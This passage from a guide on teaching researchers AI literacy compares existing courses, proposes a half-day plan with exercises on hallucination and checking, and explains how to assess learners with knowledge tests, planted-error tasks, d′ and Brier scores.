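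The University of Nottingham's two-hour course *Responsible Use of Generative AI* comes closer, as it aims to teach participants to "spot when AI output needs source checking, clarification, or rejection". Lincroft and colleagues wrote nine objectives for their study of PatchLens, the browser tool for looking inside a model. Two of the objectives address confusions that researchers often have. Learners should distinguish "the model is confident" from "the model is correct", and "the model produced X" from "the model retrieved X".

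For a half-day course, five outcomes are enough. Participants should be able to:

1. Make a false sentence out of training sentences that are all true, and explain how it came about.
2. Look up a reference on the publisher's site and decide whether it exists as cited.
3. Compare a model's summary with the article, mark the claims that go too far, and leave the accurate ones alone.
4. Say which parts of a chatbot's answer they could check outside the model, and how.
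5. Explain what they mean by "understand", and give a good argument against their own view of whether models do it.

Anyone who crosses out the whole summary fails the third outcome.

### How long the course should be

Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. It has no entry requirements and takes undergraduates and graduate students from any field. In spring 2026 the class met once a week for 2 hours and 40 minutes, with about 45 minutes of teaching, 75 of supervised practice and 20 of discussion. The four modules follow the stages of a literature review:

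- **Reading single papers.** Students read the abstract, figures, introduction and conclusion themselves, then use a model to explain unfamiliar terms and methods. They write their own conclusions before looking at any AI summary. They hand in a reading log on three papers, with page numbers for the key findings.
- **Sorting a collection.** Students draft a classification of the papers with AI help. Models tend to group papers that share keywords, even when the papers measure different things. Two people therefore classify a random quarter of the papers independently and calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance.
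- **Finding gaps.** Students look for questions that the classified papers leave open, and judge whether each one matters. They report on five.
- **Writing the review.** Undergraduates write 3,000 to 4,000 words and graduate students 4,000 to 6,000. They may use AI for drafts, but not for the text of the methods section.

Each module supplies the material for the next, so an error a student misses in the first module can reappear in the last. Students submit a log with every assignment that records their prompts, the output, their checks and the errors they found. The weekly assignments count for 60 per cent of the grade and the final review for 25 per cent.

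Gogovi tells students to verify every reference that a general chatbot generates. For tools such as Elicit, which extract information from papers they have loaded, students check a 25 per cent sample. Checking every chatbot reference is sound because looking one up is quick. The 25 per cent sample is too small for a short list, where it will often miss one or two errors.

Gogovi supports the distinction by citing an error rate of 30 to 50 per cent for bibliographic details from chatbots, which comes from papers published in 2023. Many chatbots now search before they answer, so whichever one students use, they should check whether it searched for the particular answer it gave.

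The course introduces a list of the types of hallucination only near the end of the third module, after students have met some in their own work. Gogovi found that students engaged more deeply because the list explained errors that had already puzzled them. No class received the list first for comparison, but other courses can adopt this order without extra work.

Students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the course. Their average confidence in detecting hallucinations rose from 2.88 to 4.08, almost one and a half standard deviations (d = 1.45). The average rose from 3.08 to 4.08 for verifying output (d = 1.22) and from 2.12 to 4.12 for attributing AI help correctly (d = 2.40). Confidence in reading complex papers and evaluating methods rose less, and because only 26 students completed both surveys, those smaller rises could be due to chance.

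These are large gains in confidence, but the surveys did not test whether anyone could find an error. There was also no control group, so some of the change may have come from using AI elsewhere that term. Gogovi acknowledges both limits.

The methods sections were more revealing. Students who had made their own decisions about the tools described their process accurately, while those who had let AI manage the process wrote vague accounts or described checks inaccurately. Even on a much shorter course, a trainer can ask participants to write down, from memory, what they checked and how.

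Thirteen sessions total nearly 35 hours, and students still complained that the weekly assignments were too long. Few research staff could attend such a course. *Teaching Research Writing with AI* (Akhmedjanova, Suchkova and Zharkova, 2025) studied two one-day courses of eight hours each for academic staff at HSE University in Moscow. The 19 participants in one course rated it 9.4 out of 10 on average, and the 15 in the other rated theirs 9.5. The instructors saw strong engagement but reported that eight hours in one day overloaded participants and reduced the quality of the teaching. The university's writing centre has since lengthened the format.

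Nottingham's course lasts two hours. The first covers how AI changes research, including governance and data security, and the second covers prompts, checking and repeatable workflows. Participants bring a low-risk research task, a non-sensitive document and an unresolved question. This preparation is worth copying, but the course covers so many topics that participants can't spend long on checking.

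None of these courses was compared at different lengths, so the choice of length is a matter of judgement. Checking a summary against an article takes 20 to 30 minutes, and comparing results afterwards brings the practice to about an hour. With an explanation, a demonstration and a test, the course fills half a day.

### What other courses put first

Southampton spends more time on how the models work. Its lesson on LLMs, the fourth in the course, follows lessons on machine learning and deep networks and explains attention, pretraining and later training. Participants then judge four statements true or false, such as "LLMs learn from their conversations with users, updating their knowledge in real time". That statement is false for most models, whose parameters stay fixed after release. Participants also test a chatbot's limits by asking it for three references on a niche topic, repeating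 a question and asking about a very recent event.

The lesson has a section headed "No Genuine Understanding", which takes a side in the dispute. Its summary table uses the more careful phrase "No verified understanding", and a trainer who adapts the lesson could use that wording throughout.

Aalto University's course gives more space to law, ethics and the choice of tool. *Generative AI in Research Work* (Glerean and Silva, 2026), a draft course book in seven modules, has participants compare the privacy terms of two chatbots, which is useful for anyone who works with data about people. In another exercise, two anonymous models answer the same question and participants vote for the answer that seems more nuanced and better reasoned. The vote on its own rewards good writing, so a trainer can then have participants check one factual claim in each answer and ask whether anyone wants to change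 their vote.

*Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?* is the instructor guide to Bergstrom and West's free online course. They describe it as a humanities course about when and why to use a chatbot, and when not to, and don't aim to teach how models work. Instructors can use each of the 18 lessons for an hour's seminar or fit them all into a two-week module. In one exercise, students sort possible uses of a chatbot from terrible to great. In another, they ask a chatbot for quotations from famous people and try to find the originals. When Bergstrom and West tried this, ChatGPT attributed to Noam Chomsky a sentence he never said.

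*The Nature of Bullshit*, their second lesson, defines bullshit as communication "intended to appear authoritative or persuasive", without regard to whether it is true. The definition draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who said that a liar knows the truth and leads people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't know or doesn't care what is true. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model has a mind that perceives things and that it is malfunctioning, whereas a model that invents something is doing what its designers built it to do.

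The distinction from lying helps participants who question a chatbot as if it were a witness. But "without regard to truth" describes a base model better than a model whose developers rewarded it for correct answers. The lesson also states flatly that a model's words do not refer to things in the world. This puts one side of the dispute clearly, so it would make a good debate handout.

| Course | Length | Participants | Main activity |
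|---|---|---|---|
| Lehigh (Gogovi) | 13 weeks | Students in any field | Writing a literature review with a log of AI use |
| HSE (Akhmedjanova and colleagues) | 8 hours | Academic staff | Drafting part of a paper with AI tools |
| University of Nottingham | 2 hours | Researchers and support staff | Improving prompts and checking output |
| Southampton | One lesson of a longer course | Researchers | A quiz and tests of a chatbot's limits |
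| Aalto (Glerean and Silva) | Seven modules | Researchers | Comparing models and tools |
| Bergstrom and West | 18 short lessons | Students and independent learners | Discussion |

### Who should attend, and who should teach

The clear advantage of a mixed class is that students can compare how chatbots perform in different subjects. Lehigh's students did this and found that chatbots invented references more often in narrow specialities. A chemist in a class of chemists may never learn this. The case for separate courses is that people recognise errors best in their own subject. In *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, Bergstrom and West suggest that ChatGPT might pass as an expert among radiologists, and could at least convince a neighbouring group such as surgeons.

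A trainer can explain the mechanism to everyone together and let participants practise on articles from their own fields. Pairs from different fields work especially well, because one partner can see what the other misses.

Voluntary courses attract people who already want to learn. HSE's applicants wrote motivation letters and competed for places, which probably helped the ratings. Researchers who think they have nothing to learn will stay away, and some of them may supervise doctoral students. A compulsory course reaches them but causes some resentment. The AI Act leaves this choice open, and a sensible compromise is to require the half-day course for new doctoral students and their supervisors and offer longer courses to volunteers.

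Two people should teach the course. One has to be able to explain how a model produces text and answer follow-up questions without bluffing. The other should be an active researcher or librarian who can tell a missing reference from a fabricated one. Akhmedjanova and colleagues also advise planning for mixed experience, because some participants will need help logging in while others get bored.

### Exercises that make the mechanism visible

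Dice and three sentences are enough to build a word-count model. Three computer exercises go further, and their developers have tested all of them.

**Training a small model.** *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) presents the Little Language Machine, a web page where learners train a real but tiny language model on their own laptops. Learners choose a text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and watch the output change within minutes from random characters to fairly coherent sentences. The models have two or four million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has about a hundred thousand times as many.

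Pope and Tedre set this as homework in a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university. Before and after the homework, 162 students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who pointed to the training data rose from 13 to 38 per cent. Mentions of the misconceptions that the model searches the web badly or mistranslates English results into Finnish fell from 37 to 10.

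There was no control group, and students who answer the same question twice may think harder the second time. Still, the students' written answers changed, which is better evidence than a change in confidence ratings. Many students' new explanation, that the model had too little training text or was trained too briefly, is only partly right, because a model can produce falsehoods even when all its training text is true. The dice exercise shows this, so it makes a good follow-up.

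*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMimic, a game in which players take the part of the model. Players first choose the next token from a list, and their loss goes up when they choose wrongly. They then imitate example answers, and finally pick the better of two responses, as in post-training. A trainer should remind them afterwards that real pretraining doesn't involve picking a token.

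Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 adults in the United States to the game or to a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. Their odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower, although the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 65 per cent. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

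This is the strongest design of the three, and it measured behaviour. But the game also taught players how models use emotional appeals and personalisation, and that part alone may have produced the effect, without the lesson on tokens. Resisting persuasion is also a different skill from finding a false sentence. The players were less likely to give in to either the charity or the swindler, which could be better judgement or just general wariness.

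**Looking inside a model.** Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people with no background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a web page that shows the parts of a small model at work. Afterwards, the PatchLens group answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions correctly, and the Transformer Explainer group answered 8.7. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 points in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.3 in favour of PatchLens, so Transformer Explainer may well teach more. Both groups rated their own understanding about the same.

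PatchLens got people to experiment, with 21 of its 32 users writing at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. They mostly adapted questions from the tutorial. One tutorial prompt mentions a favourite colour that the user supposedly named earlier, to show that the model has access only to the text it is given. One participant changed this to a question about their mother's name. Trainers can likewise hand out questions that participants can easily adapt to their own subject.

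Interaction alone doesn't guarantee learning. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment in which interactive web pages improved people's understanding of three other topics, but scores on the topic of language models fell in every group, including one that had no tutorial. For a half-day course, the dice are the safest choice because they need no accounts and can't crash. The Little Language Machine works well as homework the week before, and PatchLens suits groups who want to see more.

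### A half-day plan

The plan takes three and a half hours and suits about 24 people. Each participant brings a laptop and an open-access article they know well. They use a chatbot their institution has approved and do not use unpublished or personal data.

| Minutes | Step | Materials | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Diagnosis | Six questions on paper | Find out how participants explain errors now |
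| 10–45 | Hand-built model | Three sentences and a die per pair | Show how true text can lead to false text |
| 45–70 | Plausible but false | Six saved answers from a current model | Show that good writing does not separate right from wrong |
| 70–85 | Break | | |
| 85–105 | Debate on understanding | Half-page handout | Separate the dispute from the need to check |
| 105–165 | Checking practice | Participants' own articles, chatbot, log sheet | Practise external checks in a familiar field |
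| 165–190 | Test | New output, some of it correct | See what each participant can do alone |
| 190–210 | Answers and next steps | Answer sheet | Correct mistakes and plan a first real check |

**Hand-built model.** The training sentences give the birth years of Curie, Einstein and Darwin. For each new sentence, a pair rolls the die once for the name and once for the year, with two faces of the die for each option. If 12 pairs write five sentences each, about 40 of the 60 sentences should be false. The trainer asks who put the errors into the training text and lets the class work out that nobody did. The last 15 minutes cover how a real model differs, including vectors, post-training and search. Meanwhile, the second trainer and a helper sort the diagnostic sheets, starting with the questions about where a reference comes from and how participants found their last error.

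**Plausible but false.** Three of the six saved answers are right and three are wrong. Good choices for the wrong ones are a precise but false figure, a summary that claims too much and a reference that combines parts of real ones. Working without devices, participants write down how likely each answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100. The trainer then compares the average for the right answers with the average for the wrong ones. If the two are close, the participants could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. The trainer should explain that half the answers are wrong by design, and that current models do much better on ordinary questions.

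Finding wrong answers takes some preparation. A trainer should expect to ask about 13 questions, with search turned off, to collect three errors. This estimate assumes that the questions are as difficult as those in AA-Omniscience and that the model errs as often as the most accurate model on that benchmark.

**Checking practice.** Participants pair up with someone from another field.

1. Each asks the chatbot to summarise the article they brought and to suggest three related references (10 minutes).
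2. They swap screens, and each marks the sentences they would doubt in the partner's summary (10 minutes).
3. Each checks the summary of their own article against the text, looks up the references and logs what they did (30 minutes).
4. They compare the errors they found with the sentences that the outsider had doubted (10 minutes).

The last step usually matters most, because the outsider may have doubted a correct sentence and accepted an overclaim. Some summaries will contain no errors, and "checked, nothing found" is an acceptable log entry. The trainer should keep one faulty summary per broad field in reserve so that everyone has an error to find.

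If there are only two hours, the trainer can leave out the debate and the break, and spend 10 minutes on the diagnosis, 20 on the dice, 15 on the saved answers, 45 on the checking, 20 on the test and 10 on the answers. The trainer can still tell participants in a sentence or two that experts disagree about understanding.

### How courses go wrong

**The tools change.** HSE's November 2023 course covered nine tools, including ChatPDF, Jenni and Research Rabbit. Only three were in its course five months later, partly because a different instructor chose the tools. If most of the class's questions are about changes to a tool's interface, the course has become a software tutorial. Lehigh avoids this by using five tools side by side, so students learn to compare them.

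**Participants hear warnings but never practise checking.** They can all repeat the advice to "always verify", but when asked what they would open first to check a claim, they hesitate or suggest asking the chatbot again. Course designers can fix this by cutting enough slides to free an hour for checking.

**A live demonstration can fail because the model answers correctly.** Southampton's request for three references on a niche topic is risky now that many chatbots search the web, and asking for the number of letters in "strawberry" is riskier still. If the trainer announces a mistake and the screen shows a correct answer, participants will conclude that the warning is out of date. Saved output avoids this, as long as it is dated. In *Hard to understand, harder to fix*, Bergstrom and West label their ChatGPT examples with the date of the query, and some with the model as well.

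**Participants become cynical.** They laugh at every error, then reject accurate summaries too. A trainer will notice this only by counting how many correct items participants reject. Showing only failures encourages cynicism, so at least half the examples should be correct, including some impressive ones. Bergstrom and West ask students what a machine that behaves badly could still be good for, and stress that this is a real question.

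### Keeping the material current

If a new model could make a statement in the course false, the statement needs a model name and a date.

| Statement | What supports it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A model generates each token from learned probabilities | The mechanism | Keep it |
| Text outside the context window has no effect on the answer | The mechanism | Keep it |
| Free ChatGPT with GPT-5.3 Instant has a context window of 16,000 tokens | Southampton's lesson, March 2026 | Date it and check again |
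| Chatbots get 30 to 50 per cent of bibliographic details wrong | Papers from 2023 | Replace it, or teach it as history |
| Models are not capable of logical reasoning | Early 2025 course text, contradicted by the proofs of 2026 | Remove it |
| A model's words do not refer to things | One side of a philosophical dispute | Say who argues it, and give the other side |

The statement about reasoning comes from *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, Bergstrom and West's first lesson. It is in the same short principle as the durable point that models are "predictive text generators". One of the promises that a later lesson, *The First-Step Fallacy*, questions has since come true: "LLMs can't do math yet, but they will only get better".

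Some statements seem to follow from the mechanism but don't. Southampton's lesson says that a model has no way to flag its own uncertainty, although some models now abstain often. It also describes hallucination as a fundamental property rather than a bug that developers will eventually fix, but hallucination rates differ widely between models.

Bergstrom and West expected this kind of trouble. They wrote in early 2025 that new technology would prove parts of their course wrong within a year or two, and they keep a public list of additions, deletions and reversals. A smaller course can manage with a spreadsheet. For each dated claim, it should record the exact model, the date, the prompt, whether search was on, and where the claim appears in the slides. The routine is then short:

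1. On the morning of a session, run every live demonstration on the tools that participants will use, and have saved output ready.
2. After the session, add any good errors that participants found, with their permission, and any question the trainers couldn't answer.
3. Every three months, recheck the dated claims. A dozen of them should take about an hour.
4. Once a year, ask a colleague who builds or studies models to read the explanation of the mechanism, and a philosopher to read the handout on understanding.

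A "last updated" date at the top of a page doesn't show which claims anybody checked. When a new model passes a demonstration that an older one failed, the trainer can keep the demonstration in the course by showing the old and new answers together, each with its date. Participants can then discuss which parts of the lesson have changed and whether they would still check the new answer.

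## Testing what a participant has learned

The half-day plan leaves 25 minutes for a test, which a trainer can split into five minutes of written questions and 20 minutes of checking real outputs. Both are necessary because, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), knowing that models hallucinate is different from catching a hallucination in your own work under time pressure.

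### Why a confidence rating is not a test

Most published AI literacy scales ask people to rate themselves, although self-ratings are a poor guide to performance. A 2024 review, cited in Verí's *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), found 16 scales, 13 of which rely on self-ratings. *MAILS -- Meta AI Literacy Scale* (2023) introduced one of these and tested it on 300 German speakers in early November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly a fifth of them said they had never used AI.

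Verí combined three studies that compared people's self-ratings on MAILS with their scores on a knowledge test. The average correlation was 0.055, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.16, so the ratings were almost no help in predicting the scores. All three studies came from one research programme, and the largest contains an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics, so the exact figure may change. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) compared several kinds of self-rating and test score among 288 teachers, and the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24.

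Self-ratings matched test scores more closely in the PatchLens study. Lincroft and colleagues had people rate their understanding just after a knowledge test, and the ratings correlated with total scores at 0.44 in one group and 0.52 in the other. The questions had probably shown participants what they did and didn't know. But 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on all nine learning objectives, and those ratings would not help a trainer decide what to teach again.

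Those ratings also had a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the knowledge test. The usual measure of reliability, *Cronbach's alpha*, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when people who do well on one question tend to do well on the others. Test developers usually want at least 0.7. A person who ticks "4" for every question is perfectly consistent, so a high alpha doesn't show that a questionnaire measures the right thing.

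Self-ratings can also miss real learning. The workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* improved how students managed their use of a model, but no single self-rating changed reliably.

### What the knowledge tests measure

The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) has 20 multiple-choice questions on how generative AI works, how to use it, how to evaluate its output, and ethics. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) tried 25 questions on 200 students, dropped five that did not separate strong from weak performers, and gave the remaining 20 to another 355 students.

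GLAT scores also predicted how well students performed with a chatbot. Eighty-three students from health subjects interpreted charts of nurses' teamwork, first alone and then with a chatbot. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot, after allowing for their unaided scores and their general skill at reading charts. That skill was a stronger predictor, at 0.32. Self-rated proficiency with ChatGPT did not significantly predict performance.

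In *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026) gave GLAT to 6,746 first-year students at two US universities. On average, the students answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly. Only 27 per cent chose the correct answer to the question about how a language model generates text, which is that it predicts the next word from the previous ones. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. Jin and colleagues had also found 27 per cent. One of the wrong options was that the model analyses and summarises web content, which would appeal to students who think of a chatbot as a search engine.

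GLAT is better for describing a group than for judging one person. An individual's score has a standard error of about 1.9 questions, based on Finney and colleagues' figures, so a participant who gets 12 right could have a true level anywhere from about 8 to 16.

In *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025) tested 1,465 students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2023. Their test covers AI in general, including supervised learning, training data and ethics. Students got 15 of the 30 questions right on average, compared with about 7.5 expected from guessing. German students scored higher than British and American students but rated their own abilities lower.

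The average score was similar to that in a German study done before ChatGPT, so using chatbots may not teach people much about how AI works. *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test* describes a ten-question version that takes under five minutes but is less reliable.

The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), from *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), also covers AI broadly and has a section on generative AI. The table includes its short form, AICOS-S, on which the typical German-speaking adult gets 8 of 12 questions right.

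| Test | Questions | Validation sample | Reliability | What scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAT | 20 | 355 students | 0.80 | Performance on a chart task with a chatbot |
| Hornberger and colleagues | 28, after removing two | 1,465 students | 0.74 | No performance task in the study |
| AICOS | 51 | 514 adults | 0.83 | Scores on another knowledge test |
| AICOS-S | 12 | 2,131 adults | 0.71 | Scores on another knowledge test |
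| Lincroft and colleagues | 13 | 61 non-experts | 0.76 | No performance task in the study |

None of these tests was validated on working researchers. The closest group is the 61 students in Hornberger and colleagues' sample who were not on a bachelor's or master's programme, some of whom were doctoral students. *AI Literacy for Researchers*, a call for papers from the publisher Frontiers, says that higher education has no shared account of what AI literacy means for researchers, and invites validated tests based on performance. For now, trainers have to write much of their own material.

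They should expect a short quiz to be unreliable, however good the questions are. *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) used a ten-question adaptation of GLAT with more than 1.8 million vocational students, and its reliability was 0.63. A standard formula predicts the effect of doubling a test's length:

New reliability = 2 × 0.63 / (1 + 0.63) = 0.77

Finney and colleagues found exactly this value for the full 20 questions.

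### Learning from wrong answers

A *concept inventory* is a multiple-choice test in which the wrong answers match common misconceptions. The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory in physics. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the inventory's designers wanted to study the pattern of wrong answers as well as their number. Two participants with the same score may need different help if one thinks of the model as a database and the other blames every error on the prompt.

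For language models, the 13 questions by Lincroft and colleagues come closest. The wrong options include a stored database of facts, a search engine and a temporary glitch. One question was flawed because three of its four options, including the correct one, mentioned the model's "weights", a word that only one of the two groups had met. That question accounted for a quarter of the difference between the groups' scores. A trainer should therefore write questions using only terms that the course has explained.

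The six questions below, two for each of the three claims, follow the same approach. The correct answer comes first in each question, so the trainer should shuffle the options and remove the notes in brackets.

**How a model produces text**

1. *For the next token, a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. You lower the temperature. What happens?*
   - "Sydney" becomes more likely. (Correct)
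   - "Canberra" becomes more likely, because the model becomes more factual. (Confuses repeatable with accurate)
   - The model searches for the right answer. (Search engine)
   - Nothing, because the model has already looked up the answer. (Database)
2. *A chatbot opens an article on the web and answers your question about it. Where does the wording of the answer come from?*
   - The model generates it, with the article as part of its input. (Correct)
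   - The software copies it from the article. (Search engine)
   - The model finds it among the facts it stored in training. (Database)
   - The model first learns the article permanently, then recalls it. (Confuses retrieval with training)

**Why fluent text can be false**

3. *Every sentence in a model's training text is true. Can the model still produce a false one?*
   - Yes, by combining parts of true sentences. (Correct)
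   - No, unless somebody adds a false entry. (Database)
   - Only if the user writes a poor prompt. (Blames the user)
   - Yes, and almost everything it writes will be false. (Random words)
4. *A chatbot's summary says that a treatment reduced pain by 31 per cent. What is the best evidence that the summary reports the study correctly?*
   - The article gives the same figure for the same comparison. (Correct)
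   - The figure is exact and the summary is well written. (Trusts fluency)
   - The chatbot gives the same figure when you ask if it is sure. (Witness under questioning)
   - There can be no such evidence, because the summary came from AI. (Blanket distrust)

**Whether a model understands**

5. *A model trained only on text gives excellent advice on opening coconuts. How could someone who accepts Bender and Koller's argument respond?*
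   - The imitation has improved, but the words still have no connection to coconuts. (Correct)
   - They would have to accept that the model understands. (Confuses competence with grounding)
   - The advice must be wrong, because the model doesn't understand. (Confuses understanding with truth)
   - The model must have copied the advice word for word. (Assumes that sceptics must deny the ability)
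6. *Why do Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's word "Peano" might refer to the mathematician?*
   - The model may share in a use of the name that goes back to him. (Correct)
   - The model knows enough true facts about him. (Confuses reference with knowledge)
   - The model's sentences about him are usually true. (Confuses reference with truth)
   - The model has seen pictures of him. (Assumes that only perception can connect words to things)

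A convinced sceptic and a convinced believer should both be able to get full marks on the last two. The trainer can check this by asking one of each to try them beforehand. Hornberger and colleagues ran a similar statistical check for nationality, and removed two questions because students of equal ability did better on them in some countries than in others.

Multiple-choice questions can't test whether participants can argue against their own view, which is one of the course outcomes. A trainer with a few more minutes can ask participants to write that opposing argument in two sentences, and mark how accurately they present it.

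With four options per question, someone who guesses on all six questions has about a 4 per cent chance of getting at least four right, so this could easily happen once in a class of 24. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) corrected GLAT scores for guessing. The usual correction subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so guessing earns zero on average. The pattern of answers is still more useful than the total. For example, a participant who chooses the database answer in questions 1, 2 and 3 needs to go over the mechanism again.

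### A test with planted errors

The second part of the test consists of 20 short outputs from a current model, each with the passage it describes. Ten of the outputs contain one error each, and the other ten contain none. Participants have one minute for each output, which is enough time to compare a sentence or two with a paragraph but not to read an article.

In an invented example, the source reports that 84 nurses on night shifts made fewer mistakes in a dose-calculation exercise after a 20-minute nap. A sound summary would be "In a study of 84 night-shift nurses, a 20-minute nap reduced mistakes in a dose-calculation exercise." The version with an error would be "Short naps reduce medication errors among nurses." It reads just as well, but it leaves out the night shift and presents mistakes in an exercise as real medication errors.

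To build the test, a trainer can:

1. Ask the model to summarise findings from at least ten articles in the participants' fields. Peh and colleagues note that performance on one task predicts performance on another only weakly, so 20 sentences about one article would be a poor test.
2. Check every output against its source, with a second person checking independently. Otherwise a participant may lose a point for spotting an error that the trainer missed.
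3. Change one detail in each of ten outputs. Useful changes include a missing comparison group, a wrong unit, a recommendation that the source doesn't make, and a reference with the wrong authors. The rest of the model's wording should stay the same, so that style doesn't give the error away.
4. Ask participants to mark each output "use" or "reject", name any fault, and write down how sure they are of their decision, from 50 to 100 per cent. They should not know how many outputs contain errors.

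A participant may reject a faulty summary for a reason unrelated to its error, so the trainer should count separately how many rejections name the error.

Some errors matter much more than others. Peh and colleagues cite a medical school where many candidates with high overall marks missed steps essential to patient safety. A trainer can choose one or two errors that nobody in the group should miss, such as a wrong dose, and report the results for those errors separately from the total.

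### Scoring the decisions

The number of errors caught is a bad score, because anyone can catch all ten by rejecting everything. *Signal detection theory*, which Peh and colleagues also use for checking tasks, solves this by combining two rates. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the participant rejects. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of sound outputs that they reject. The measure of sensitivity is:

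d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, a positive number for higher proportions and a negative number for lower ones. In a spreadsheet, NORM.S.INV calculates it.

Suppose that Ana catches 8 of the 10 errors and wrongly rejects 3 of the 10 sound outputs:

d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.3) = 0.84 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.37

Ben rejects everything. His two rates are the same, so his d′ is zero and he shows no discrimination at all.

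| Participant | Errors caught (of 10) | Sound outputs rejected (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 3 | 15 | 1.37 |
| Ben, who rejects everything | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Carla, who accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| David | 6 | 1 | 15 | 1.53 |

Ana and David make the same number of correct decisions but different mistakes. Ana would be safer for checking a clinical guideline, where a missed error could do harm. David would discard fewer good summaries when sorting hundreds of them for a first look. Their d′ values are too close to show this difference, so the trainer should also give participants both rates.

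The formula fails when a rate is 0 or 100 per cent, because z is then infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Ben's rates both become 10.5/11, so his d′ is still zero. The correction also lowers Ana's score to 1.22, so the trainer should apply it to everyone or to nobody.

Twenty outputs are also too few to measure one person's ability precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval around Ana's 1.37 runs from about 0.2 to 2.6. She is probably doing better than chance, but the test can't show that David is better than she is. Four times as many outputs would halve the width of the interval.

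### Scoring confidence

The confidence ratings show whether participants know when they might be wrong. The *Brier score* compares each rating, p, with the outcome, o, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose that a participant is 90 per cent sure of ten decisions and gets six right. Each right decision adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81:

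(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33

Another participant also gets six right, but says 60 per cent each time:

(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24

The second participant made just as many mistakes but judged their own accuracy correctly. Even so, their score of 0.24 is hardly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50 per cent. A third participant who says 90 per cent for the six right decisions and 60 per cent for the four wrong ones scores 0.15, because they are less confident about the decisions they get wrong. Knowing which decisions to doubt is the most useful skill for a researcher with limited time, who can then spend it on the doubtful items.

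Participants can't improve their expected Brier score, where lower is better, by overstating or understating their confidence. Someone who believes they have a 60 per cent chance of being right can expect a score of 0.24 if they report 60 per cent and 0.33 if they report 90 per cent. The trainer should explain this before the test. Similarly, penalties for wrong answers can discourage models from guessing.

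### When participants use AI to answer

A participant can photograph a question and send it to a chatbot. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) submitted screenshots of 21 physics questions to three models. GPT-5.2 consistently failed one question because of a problem in the English translation, so a question that a chatbot gets wrong may simply be badly worded.

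Participants should answer the six written questions on paper, with their devices put away. They can use AI on the checking test, because researchers will have it when they check real work. A model can find many overstatements by comparing a summary with its source, and a participant who thinks of using one this way has learned something useful. But if pasting the whole test into a chatbot is enough to pass, the score doesn't measure what the participant has learned.

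Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best such shortcut the *AI floor*. If c is the floor and P is the probability that a particular participant succeeds, the share of the item's information about that participant that remains is:

1 − c/P

If the floor is 0.6 and a participant succeeds 80 per cent of the time, this is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. The trainer would need four such items to learn as much as from one item that the chatbot could never pass.

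The trainer can estimate the score a chatbot would get on its own by running each item through it several times, both as a plain copy of the task and with a prompt such as "find the error in this summary". If the chatbot fails an item in all 29 of 29 runs, the trainer can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate on that item is below 10 per cent. Few trainers will do this for 20 items. Making the items harder may also not be enough, since Peh and colleagues found in about 700 simulated runs that a current model could overcome many familiar ways of making a task hard. It is easier to ban chatbots from the checking test and allow only the sources.

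Tests that participants take at home can also produce scores that are too low, because some people barely try. Finney and colleagues' students took GLAT remotely and unsupervised, and their scores didn't affect their grades. The 61 who said they always rely on AI for academic work averaged 6.9 out of 20, when guessing would average 5. Finney and colleagues link low scores to overuse of AI, but "always" was also the last option on the scale, so some of these students may have clicked through without trying.

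### Questions that date or are too easy

GLAT includes a statement that a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial market trends accurately in real time. The official answer is "true", because of the model's knowledge cutoff. A participant whose chatbot searches the web could reasonably disagree. Adding "without access to search" would fix the question. Hornberger and colleagues reworded 12 of their 30 questions to make them less sensitive to changes in technology.

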